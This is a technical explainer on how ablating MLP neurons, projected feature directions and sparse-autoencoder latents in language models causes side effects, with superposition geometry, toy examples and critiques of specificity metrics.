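# Side effects of ablating neurons, feature directions and sparse-autoencoder latents

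## Neurons, directions and latents as things to intervene on

Ablation means switching off part of a neural network while it runs, either to learn what the part does or to stop the network from doing something. In a language model, which predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, the part can be as small as a single number among the many thousands the model computes for each token. A small ablation may be an attractive way to remove one concept or fact from a model, because it takes no retraining. But a part that helps with one fact may also help with unrelated tasks, in which case switching it off damages those too. The intended change is the target effect of the edit, and any other change is a side effect. An edit has high specificity when its target effect is large compared with its side effects.

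Researchers mostly edit neurons, feature directions and latents. Neurons are built into the model. Feature directions, which researchers have to find, are directions in the space of the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer), and each represents one concept. Latents are units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate small network that researchers train on the model's activations to break them into simpler pieces. Superposition, a popular theory of how networks store information, implies that editing neurons should be the least precise of the three.

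### The residual stream and the MLP block

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each token and has every layer add something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which works on each token separately. If $a^{(l)}$ and $m^{(l)}$ are the outputs of the two blocks in layer $l$, the stream after that layer is

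$$r^{(l)} = r^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)}.$$

A block "reads" the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds a vector. That vector stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

The MLP block works in two steps. It multiplies the stream by a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ to get a longer vector and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each number in that vector separately. Then a second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, the down-projection, brings the result back to the size of the stream. Leaving out biases and normalisation,

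$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, r), \qquad m = W_{\text{out}}\, h = \sum_j h_j w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{out}}$. An MLP neuron is one coordinate $h_j$ of the vector $h$, after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. It has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$ that determines when it is active and a vector $w_j$ that it adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. In BERT-base, an early transformer with twelve layers, the stream has 768 coordinates and each MLP block has 3,072 neurons.

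The 768 coordinates of the stream are not the same sort of thing as neurons, though many papers call them neurons too. You can multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by any rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse, and the model will compute the same outputs with different coordinates. So the architecture gives no reason to expect coordinate 412 to be more meaningful than a random direction.

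Inside the MLP block, the choice of axes affects the result because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Suppose two neurons have the values 1 and −1 just before a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture encourages meaningful features to line up with the coordinates, though they may not.

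Residual coordinates are not perfectly arbitrary in practice. In trained transformers, a few have values up to twenty times larger than any other coordinate. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outliers in a typical layer of a model whose stream had 1,280 coordinates. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers. The outliers vanished from the stream, and these models performed as well as the ordinary one, so the model does not depend on having outliers. Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

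The distinction matters for reading the literature because a "neuron baseline" can use either kind of coordinate. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, typically reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates of a privileged basis. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, define a neuron as a component of a layer's hidden state, and Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, use the word for residual coordinates. The term "MLP" is ambiguous too. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier work on tracing computations through a model used the MLP's output $m$ as the baseline. Unlike $h$, $m$ comes after the down-projection and has no privileged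 basis. Poor results for residual coordinates are therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes ablation harder than it would be if each neuron stood for one concept. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

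The leading explanation assumes that a network represents each feature of its input as a direction in activation space. If features 1, 2 and so on have strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and directions $d_1, d_2, \dots$, the activation is the sum $x_1 d_1 + x_2 d_2 + \dots$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, with some overlap between their directions. The overlap does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together, and the nonlinearity can filter out small amounts of interference. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in very small networks. When the features were dense, a network kept the most important ones at right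 angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network began to store extra ones in overlapping directions.

Ablating neurons is an imprecise way to remove a feature. One feature is spread over many neurons, so switching off a single neuron removes only part of it. Each neuron also carries a share of many features, so switching off enough neurons to remove the target also removes parts of other features.

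Polysemanticity and superposition are different, and the difference affects which fix would work. A network could have no more features than dimensions, all at right angles, and still have polysemantic neurons because the feature directions do not line up with the neurons. Neel Nanda's glossary of interpretability terms makes this point, in a passage quoted in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*. In that case, a rotation would separate the features. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which one neuron is either on or off and four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln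 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

### Finding directions, with labels and without

A researcher who knows which concept to look for can use labelled examples to estimate its direction. The simplest method subtracts the average activation over texts without the concept from the average over texts that contain it. The weights of a linear probe, a classifier trained to detect the concept from the activations, also give a direction. Distributed alignment search, which Chaudhary and Geiger use, relies on causal effects instead. It learns a rotation of the activation space such that copying certain rotated coordinates from one run of the model into another changes the answer in the intended way. For example, copying the "country" coordinates from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should make the model place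 Paris in Japan.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes an activation vector $x$, which may come from the residual stream or from the MLP block, and computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i d_i.$$

The first equation is the encoder and the second is the decoder. The numbers $z_i$ are the latents, usually many more of them than $x$ has coordinates, and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild $x$. Training minimises

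$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The reasoning is that if the model really does build its activations from a few sparse features at a time, a dictionary of directions that rebuilds them from a few pieces at a time ought to find those features. Nothing in the loss checks that it has. Many newer SAEs change how the sparsity comes about. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, note that the $\lVert z \rVert_1$ penalty also shrinks the latents that should be large. The TopK variant avoids the penalty by keeping a fixed number of latents per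 input, and the JumpReLU variant learns a threshold for each latent.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, stress that a latent's encoder weights determine when it fires, while its decoder direction $d_i$ is what it contributes when it does. The weights and the direction need not point the same way. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced them to match in their main experiments, but Bricken and colleagues did not.

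A latent is much like an MLP neuron in that both have input weights, a nonlinearity and an output vector. But a neuron's weights come from training the model to predict text, which doesn't push each neuron to represent only one thing, whereas a latent's weights come from learning a sparse description of the model's activations. The neuron is also part of the model itself, while the latent is part of an approximation to it.

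### Ways of switching something off

Every edit below adds a multiple of a fixed vector to an activation. The edits differ in which vector they add, how much of it they add, and on which tokens. $\bar{h}_j$ is a neuron's average activation over a dataset, $d$ is a feature direction of length one, and $c$ is a number the researcher picks.

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Where it changes anything |
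|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation of an MLP neuron | $m - h_j w_j$ | Wherever the neuron is not already at zero |
| Mean ablation of an MLP neuron | $m - (h_j - \bar{h}_j)\, w_j$ | Almost everywhere |
| Projecting out a direction | $x - (d \cdot x)\, d$ | Almost everywhere |
| Zero ablation of a latent | $x - z_i d_i$ | Only where the latent fires |
| Clamping a latent to $c$ | $x + (c - z_i)\, d_i$ | Only where the latent fires |

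If a neuron's activation is seldom zero, zero ablation puts the model in a state that never occurred in training. Mean ablation is meant to avoid this by replacing the activation with its average, which removes the neuron's information about the particular input but keeps its typical contribution.

Projecting out a direction $d$ removes the activation's entire component along $d$ on every token where the researcher applies it. This can also affect features unrelated to the target, because any feature that overlaps with $d$ contributes to the product $d \cdot x$. Ablating a latent is more selective because the encoder acts as a gate, leaving tokens unchanged when the latent is inactive. Cunningham and colleagues used an intermediate method that lowers the activation along a latent's direction only until the latent stops firing.

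Clamping fixes a latent at a chosen value $c$ whenever it fires. With $c = 0$, it is the same as zero ablation. Researchers who want a stronger effect often choose a negative $c$, which pushes the activation past zero. A ReLU encoder never outputs a negative number, so the SAE could not have produced this state by itself.

There is a trap in all latent edits. An SAE never rebuilds $x$ exactly, and the leftover $e = x - \hat{x}$ is its reconstruction error. A careless edit changes a latent, runs the decoder and hands the result to the rest of the model, which throws $e$ away on every token whether or not the latent fired. The damage can be large. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40, and they had not edited any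 latent at all. The remedy is to add the error back. If $z'$ is the edited set of latents and $D$ the matrix whose columns are the decoder directions, Lamsiyah and colleagues write the error-preserving edit as

$$x' = x + D(z' - z),$$

which does nothing when $z' = z$. The last two rows of the table are special cases of it. A study that drops the error charges the latent for damage that the SAE as a whole has done.

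### Where the prediction came from

Editing single units is older than SAEs. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the MLP neurons in BERT that express particular facts, such as that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. They raised each neuron's activation in steps from zero to its normal value and added up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded at each step. They kept the neurons that scored highly across many wordings of the same fact, which left about four per fact out of nearly 37,000 in the model. Setting these neurons' activations to zero cut the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%.

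Dai and colleagues also made an early check for side effects. To erase a whole relation, such as where people were born, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their output vectors $w_j$ to zero, which amounts to zero ablation on every input. Perplexity on place-of-birth prompts roughly doubled, from 1,450 to 2,996, while perplexity on other relations rose only 1.1%. Erasing work locations had a larger side effect, raising perplexity on other relations by 10.1%. These results are encouraging for neurons, but the check covered prompts about other facts and not the model's general abilities. Two facts with the same relation also shared an average of 1.23 of their four or so neurons, so editing one birthplace might well disturb another.

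The SAE papers of 2023 offered what looked like a better unit. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer and studied, among others, a latent for Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent fires. The latent's decoder direction gives sizeable weight to 27 neurons. The single neuron whose activity most resembles it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, with Arabic only a sliver. It is easy to see the appeal. Somebody who wanted to suppress Arabic by ablating that neuron would be interfering with several other languages, whereas the latent seems to offer Arabic alone. (Not all of Arabic: the latent is silent on the common prefix "al-", where another latent fires instead.)

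Bricken and colleagues said a good decomposition should allow, among other things, predictable changes to a network's behaviour, and Cunningham and colleagues hoped for "targeted model editing". These were still hopes rather than findings about side effects, and a latent that is easier to interpret isn't necessarily safer to remove. In their editing experiment, Cunningham and colleagues compared latents with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and not with MLP neurons.

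If superposition holds, suppressing SAE latents should cause fewer side effects than ablating MLP neurons when both edits achieve the same target effect. This prediction assumes that the neurons involved in the behaviour are badly polysemantic, and Arora and colleagues dispute the common belief that neurons are too tangled to be useful units. It also assumes that latents match the features the model itself uses, which the SAE's training does not guarantee. Superposition gives no clear ranking of latents against directions found with labels. The labels specify which concept to look for, but a latent has a gate, which limits the edit to inputs where the latent is active.

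## How removing one feature disturbs others

A little geometry is enough to show where the prediction about neurons and latents comes from, and where it breaks down. Write an activation as the sum of its features, $x = a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots$, with strengths $a_i$ and directions $f_i$ of length one. A later layer that looks for feature $i$ along its own direction gets the number

$$f_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(f_i \cdot f_j),$$

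which is the feature's readout. The first term is the signal. The sum is interference from whatever other features are active, and it vanishes if they are all at right angles to $f_i$.

Projecting out a direction $u$ of length one changes the readout of any feature $f$ by $-(u \cdot x)(u \cdot f)$. If $f$ is the only active feature, with strength $a$, then $u \cdot x = a\,(u \cdot f)$, and the readout falls from $a$ to

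$$a\left[1 - (u \cdot f)^2\right].$$

Removing the direction $u$ reduces the readout of a feature $f$ by a fraction $(u \cdot f)^2$. The overlap is squared because it determines both how much of $f$ lies along $u$ and how much that part contributed to the readout. An overlap of 0.1 therefore reduces the readout by 1%, while an overlap of 0.5 reduces it by 25%. Zeroing a neuron is the special case in which $u$ is a coordinate axis, so $u \cdot f$ is the feature's coordinate on that neuron.

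### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting example has two neurons and three features, at 120° to one another:

$$f_1 = (0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad f_2 = (-0.87,\ 0.5), \qquad f_3 = (0,\ -1).$$

Any two of them have an overlap of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues found triangles like this in their trained toy networks. The table shows how much of its readout each feature loses when it is active alone.

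| Edit | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero neuron 1 | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Zero neuron 2 | 25% | 25% | 100% |
| Project out $f_1$ | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Ablate an SAE latent for $f_1$ | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Zeroing neuron 1 to remove $f_1$ harms $f_2$ just as much. The damage is worse than the percentages suggest, because both features end up as the same activation, (0, 0.5), so later layers cannot distinguish them. Zeroing a neuron is not always this harmful. Neuron 2 lies along $f_3$, so zeroing it removes $f_3$ exactly as well as ablating the feature's own direction.

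The first three rows each add up to 150% because, when $N$ feature directions cover $n$ dimensions evenly, removing any one direction destroys $N/n$ features' worth of readout in total, here 3/2. Choosing a better direction only puts more of that loss on the target. Rearranging the features can't avoid the loss either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives a lower bound of $N(N-n)/n$ on the sum of squared overlaps between different features, and the triangle meets this bound exactly.

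Projecting out one feature disturbs each of the others less in a layer of realistic size. With 16,000 features spread evenly over 2,000 dimensions, it removes all of the target feature and a total of seven features' worth from the rest, or about 0.04% of each. Zeroing neurons can disturb the others much more. If the target has equal weight on all 2,000 neurons, removing half of it means zeroing half the layer, which also removes half of the average other feature. Real features can be concentrated in far fewer neurons, as the Arabic-script latent was.

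Ablating a neuron can also disturb several features at once without any superposition. If two features are at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neuron axes, zeroing either neuron removes half of each feature, whereas projecting out one feature's direction leaves the other unchanged.

### How the gate helps the latent

The latent in the table has encoder and decoder directions both equal to $f_1$ and no bias, so its activation is $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 \cdot x)$. When $f_2$ is active alone at strength 1, $f_1 \cdot x = -0.5$, so the latent is zero and ablating it changes nothing. When the latent fires, ablating it subtracts $(f_1 \cdot x)\,f_1$, the same vector that projecting out $f_1$ would subtract. The only advantage of ablating the latent over projecting out $f_1$ is that it leaves most tokens unchanged, because the latent is inactive on them.

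Ablating a latent can do much less damage than projecting out its direction, because it changes nothing when the latent is inactive. Suppose $f_2$ and $f_3$ are both active at 1 and $f_1$ is absent. The activation is $f_2 + f_3 = -f_1$, so projecting out $f_1$ leaves zero and erases both features. The latent for $f_1$ is inactive, so ablating it leaves the readouts of $f_2$ and $f_3$ at 0.5.

### Where the latent fails

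When $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both active at 1, the activation is (0, 1), and the latent's activation is 0.5 instead of 1 because $f_2$ lowers it. Ablating the latent therefore removes only half of $f_1$, and it moves the readout of $f_2$ from 0.5 to 0.75. The new readout is closer to $f_2$'s true strength of 1, but it differs from the 0.5 that the later layers were trained to use in this situation.

More generally, if $f_1$ has strength $a$ and $f_2$ has strength $b$, the latent's activation is $a - b/2$, or zero if that is negative. When $f_2$ is at least twice as strong as $f_1$, the activation is therefore zero even though the latent's own feature is present. If all three features are equally active, the activation is (0, 0), and as Shi and colleagues point out, no decoder can distinguish this from an input with no features.

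A different encoder would reduce the error from one neighbour but increase the error from the other. With encoder weights (0.58, 1), the latent has the right activation when $f_1$ and $f_2$ are both at 1, but an activation of zero when $f_1$ and $f_3$ are. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) analyse this trade-off in general in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. How much one feature changes the activation of another's latent depends on the latent's encoder weights and the first feature's decoder direction, so two features can affect each other's latents by different amounts.

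*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where one feature is on and the other off, from simultaneous interference, where both are on. Toy networks tolerate the alternating kind and seem to avoid overlap between features that often occur together. If so, ablating a latent is less likely to disturb others that are active at the same time. This may be less true of related concepts, because correlated features can make constructive use of their overlap, as Costa and Tolooshams note. Precise edits are often meant to remove a concept while sparing its close relatives.

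Clamping can do far more damage than ablation. Let $f_1$ be active alone at 1, and clamp its latent to −20. The edit adds $-21 f_1$ to the activation, which moves the readout of $f_2$ by $-21 \times -0.5 = 10.5$, from −0.5 to 10. The same happens to $f_3$, so two features that are absent from the input each look ten times as strong as when they are present. Zero ablation on the same token would have moved the readout of $f_2$ only from −0.5 to 0, and a ReLU outputs 0 for both values. Elhage and colleagues observed that a ReLU makes negative interference harmless when only one feature is active, and that their networks tended to learn negative overlaps where possible. Clamping a latent to a negative value makes this interference positive, and therefore harmful.

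### Three sources of side effects

If an edit adds $\delta d$ to the activation and a later layer reads along a direction $r$, the edit changes what that layer reads by $\delta\,(r \cdot d)$. Averaging the square of this over the tokens where nothing should have changed gives

$$\text{mean squared side effect} = p \times \overline{\delta^2} \times (r \cdot d)^2,$$

where $p$ is the share of those tokens on which the edit acts and $\overline{\delta^2}$ is the average squared push when it does. So the damage depends on how often the edit acts off target, how large the push is, and how far its direction overlaps with what later layers read.

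To see how these trade off, we can consider a hypothetical set of tokens on which $f_2$ is active at 1 and $f_3$ is absent. On one in a hundred of these tokens, $f_1$ is also active at 1. The side effect is the change in the readout of $f_2$.

| Edit | Tokens changed | Size of push | Overlap | Mean squared side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project out $f_1$ | 100% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Ablate the latent | 1% | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.0006 |
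| Clamp the latent to −20 | 1% | 20.5 | −0.5 | 1.05 |

Because of the gate, latent ablation disturbs other features only a hundredth as much as projection does. Clamping disturbs them about 17 times as much as projection, even though it also acts on only 1% of the tokens.

In real models, too, projection acts on almost every input. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a fitted direction at every layer to suppress an unwanted way of responding. In one test, the behaviour fell from 21 of 50 answers to 9, but the edit changed the text of every answer, including those that had never shown the behaviour. The changed answers were not necessarily worse. Removing a random direction left the count at 19, roughly as the formula predicts, because removing a random direction in $n$ dimensions takes away on average only $1/n$ of any feature.

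Some evidence also suggests that the size of these disturbances matters for performance. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines collateral damage as the average squared change along feature directions other than the target. On six benchmarks, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell as collateral damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. However, I expect that steering strength alone explains much of this correlation, since steering harder in any direction tends to increase the damage and lower accuracy.

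Evidence for the role of overlap is more mixed. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained an SAE with a penalty on overlapping decoder directions and adapted Gemma 2 2B to work with it. They then replaced the latent for one first name with the latent for another while the model solved maths problems. The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, against 62.2% without the penalty, and the maths was about as good. The penalty mainly improved the intended change, since a measure of how much of the original wording survived rose only from 0.763 to 0.773, and weaker penalties lowered it.

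Overlap can also reduce the push an edit needs. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) added decoder directions to the activations of several models and recorded the smallest push that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points. Latents with many close neighbours tended to need a smaller push, probably because it also activated neighbours that promote refusal. The study did not measure side effects, so it does not show whether these latents cause more damage than isolated ones when both are pushed far enough to produce the same target effect.

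### What the toy leaves out

The example assumes that later layers read $f_2$ along $f_2$ itself, but they may not. If a layer reads it along (−0.58, 1), which is at right angles to $f_1$, even the clamp to −20 would not affect the reading, though the layer would pick up more interference from $f_3$. Overlap between decoder directions is therefore only a proxy for overlap between the direction being changed and the directions that later layers read along. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested this proxy by steering four models along 300 latents each and counting how many latents in a later layer changed. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was how crowded a latent's decoder direction was, with a rank correlation of 0.466. In Pythia-70M, geometry predicted the count poorly, and in both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.1-8B the best predictor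 was how strongly the direction affected the model's output scores.

Later layers are also nonlinear, so a small disturbance may have no effect if a neuron stays below its threshold, or may push the neuron over it. A large disturbance can weaken other features even if their directions don't overlap with the ablated one. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, point out that most modern transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each block reads it. Suppose $f_1$ and an unrelated feature at right angles to it are both active at 1. Clamping the latent for $f_1$ to −20 makes the activation vector about 14 times longer, so rescaling leaves the unrelated feature 93% weaker than it would otherwise be. The loss would be smaller in a real model, where many other features contribute to the length, but it would affect all of them.

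SAE dictionaries are also imperfect. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy network with known features, so each latent could be checked against them. When one feature was active at a time, ablating a latent in the better SAE typically changed its target feature over a hundred times more than the average other feature. But for two of the 22 features, the latent whose decoder direction matched almost perfectly never fired when the feature was active. Each of these features pointed in the opposite direction to another feature, and the SAE had learned one latent for the pair. In a language model, one concept can also be split among several latents. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that ablating a single latent rarely changed the behaviour it was known to be involved in.

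That pushes researchers towards editing groups of units, where the effects on each readout add up. Projecting out $f_1$ alone removes a quarter of $f_3$'s readout, but projecting out both $f_1$ and $f_2$ removes the whole plane, including $f_3$. Ablating the latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$ still doesn't change the readout of $f_3$ when neither fires. But if both features are active at 1 and both latents are clamped to −20, the readout of $f_3$ moves by 20.5, twice as far as with one clamp. In a larger group, the effects may partly cancel. If a hundred latents each move some readout by 0.1 in unrelated directions, the total change is typically about 1, but it is 10 if they all move the readout the same way.

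## How to set up a fair comparison

To test whether editing latents causes fewer side effects than editing neurons, a researcher has to decide which units to edit, how many, how strongly, and what to count as damage. Any of these decisions can determine the result in advance. For example, if a study edits neurons more strongly than latents, the neuron edits will probably look more damaging, whether or not superposition contributes to the damage.

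### Choosing the units

The neurons should be MLP neurons, not residual coordinates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) correctly uses neurons from just before the down-projection. By contrast, Fereidouni and colleagues edit residual coordinates after the last block.

Ideally, the latents come from the same activation as the neurons. Li and Subramani's do not, because their SAEs take the residual stream as input, which also contains the output of the attention blocks. A difference between their neuron and latent results could therefore come from the location rather than the kind of unit. Fereidouni and colleagues avoid this problem by editing coordinates and latents at the same point. An SAE trained on MLP neuron activations would allow neurons and latents to be compared at the same location.

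Both sides also need the same selection rule and the same examples. Li and Subramani rank neurons and latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each unit contributes to the correct answer. To calculate it, they pair each prompt with a corrupted version that has a different answer, then multiply the change in a unit's activation between the two by the gradient, which is how strongly the probability of the correct answer responds to that unit. They ablate the units that rank in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples. They measure the damage on 200 other examples, which matters because searching hundreds of thousands of units will turn up some that look important only by chance.

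Researchers can easily treat the two sides differently by accident. Fereidouni and colleagues leave out any latent that fires on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples, but don't filter residual coordinates this way. For one test in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) choose the latents by training a mask on 7,000 labelled examples. Training the SAE needed no labels, but choosing the latents did, so any neurons or directions compared with them should be chosen using the same 7,000 examples.

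Editing equal numbers of latents and neurons can make a comparison unfair, because one latent can have as much effect as many neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, Li and Subramani's rule selected an average of 226 latents and 2,242 neurons, and editing either set damaged the tasks about equally. Editing only 226 neurons would have compared a strong edit with a weak one. Counts are hard to compare even between SAEs, since 20 latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. It is better to test a range of counts, as Karvonen and colleagues do with 5 to 500 latents.

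### Choosing the strength and the behaviour to protect

Ablation involves choices too, though they are less obvious than the strength of steering or clamping. When Li and Subramani set the same neurons to their average activation instead of zero, their main specificity score rose from 29.4 to 36.1 points. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, weaken each latent by a different amount. The latent most specific to the forget set keeps about 2% of its activation, while the least specific of the chosen latents keeps all of it.

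The side effects that a study finds depend on what it tests. In their unlearning test, Karvonen and colleagues try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology, then check whether the model can still answer questions on US history, geography, computer science and human aging. An edit that also erased most of the model's knowledge of school biology could pass this test. A good test therefore includes subjects closely related to the target, which are probably the easiest to damage, as well as distant subjects and ordinary text. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) scores steering methods on eleven side-effect measures, and the methods rank differently depending on the measure.

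Duan measures side effects inside the model by dividing the number of later-layer latents that change by the size of the edit's effect on the output. This doesn't require guessing which abilities will suffer, but a latent can change without affecting any of the model's answers.

### Scores for specificity

The simplest score subtracts the side effect from the target effect. Fereidouni and colleagues measure how far accuracy falls on the target concept and subtract the average fall on the other concepts:

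$$\Delta = D_{\text{target}} - \overline{D}_{\text{others}}.$$

Suppose accuracy on sports articles falls from 90% to 40%, while accuracy on three other topics falls by 2, 4 and 9 points. The score is the drop on sports minus the average drop on the other topics, or 50 − 5 = 45 points. Karvonen and colleagues use the same subtraction in a test called targeted probe perturbation, but they measure the accuracy of linear probes that read the activations, so their test does not show whether the model's own answers change.

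Li and Subramani's specificity gap compares the effects of different edits on the same task. It is the damage that ablating a task's own units does to that task, minus the average damage that ablating other tasks' units does to it. In this invented example, each row is an edit and each number is a drop in accuracy, in points.

| Units ablated | Addition | Spelling | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
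| Addition's | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Spelling's | 5 | 55 | 10 |
| Translation's | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The specificity gap for addition, calculated from the first column, is 60 − (5 + 5)/2 = 55 points. The difference in drops, calculated from the first row, is only 60 − (50 + 40)/2 = 15 points. Addition has a large gap even though ablating its units severely impairs spelling and translation. That damage lowers the gaps for the other two tasks to 25 points each. Both scores average 35 points over the three tasks, so the average gap reflects side effects even though the gap for a single task may not.

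Li and Subramani state the gap between neurons and latents as a percentage of each task's original accuracy. Accuracy can fall further on a task that starts at 100% than on one that starts at 57%.

The disentangle score comes from *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for changing one attribute of an entity while keeping the rest. It is the average of two fractions:

$$\text{disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Isolation}).$$

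Cause is the share of prompts on which the edit produces the intended new answer, and Isolation is the share on which a different attribute keeps its old value. The score is the average of the two. If the model places Paris in Japan on 70 of 100 prompts and still gives French as the city's language on 90 of 100, the score is 0.8.

For unlearning, Hatua and colleagues divide instead of subtracting. If $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_R$ are the increases in the model's loss (its average prediction error) on the forget set and the retain set, forget–retain selectivity is

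$$S = \frac{\Delta_F + \epsilon}{\Delta_R + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon = 0.00001$ keeps the ratio finite when the retain loss does not change. An edit that adds 1.0 to the forget loss and 0.2 to the retain loss has a selectivity of 5.

These scores may miss damage to ordinary text, so many studies also report how much the edit increases loss or perplexity on such text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so increases in it are hard to compare between models. Adding 0.1 to a loss of 2.3 raises perplexity by 1.0, but adding 0.1 to a loss of 3.3 raises it by 2.9. Averages can also hide rare damage. An edit that adds 2 to the loss on one token in a thousand raises the average loss by only 0.002.

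### How a bad edit can get a good score

An edit can get a disentangle score of 0.5 without separating the attributes at all.

| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Disentangle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Replace Paris's whole activation vector with Tokyo's | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change the country selectively, as above | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Replacing the whole vector makes the model treat Paris as Tokyo in every respect. If the two cities share a language in a fifth of the test pairs, Isolation rises to 0.2 and the score to 0.6, which is higher than the score for doing nothing.

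The difference in drops can give a positive score to an edit that ruins accuracy on every concept. Suppose the model starts with 90% accuracy on the target concept and an average of 50% on the others, and the edit reduces all of these to zero. The score is 90 − 50 = 40 points out of a possible 90.

A single score can also hide side effects in real results. In one of Fereidouni and colleagues' tests on parts of speech, suppressing latents scored higher than suppressing residual coordinates (0.302 against 0.224), but it also reduced accuracy on the other parts of speech by more (0.278 against 0.051). In a test on news topics, switching off the chosen latents completely scored 0.602 on accuracy but 0.006 on confidence, because the model's confidence in the right answer fell almost equally for every topic. Readers can spot these side effects only if a study reports them separately from the target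 effect.

Ratios tend to make weak edits look better than they are. An edit that adds 0.01 to the forget loss and 0.001 to the retain loss has a selectivity of about 10, twice that of the much stronger edit above. If the retain loss doesn't change, selectivity is about 1,000. Selectivity can also be negative, because weak edits sometimes improve unrelated behaviour, as *Does Steering Break Your Model?* found for some steering methods.

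### Comparing methods at equal target effect

Weak edits often look specific because side effects can grow faster than the target effect. For instance, under the formula given for it, the mean squared side effect quadruples when the push doubles. The next table shows two invented methods whose side effects grow with the square of the target effect. All drops are in points of accuracy.

| Edit | Drop on target | Drop on others | Ratio | Difference |
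|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, weak | 20 | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| Neurons, strong | 60 | 36 | 1.7 | 24 |
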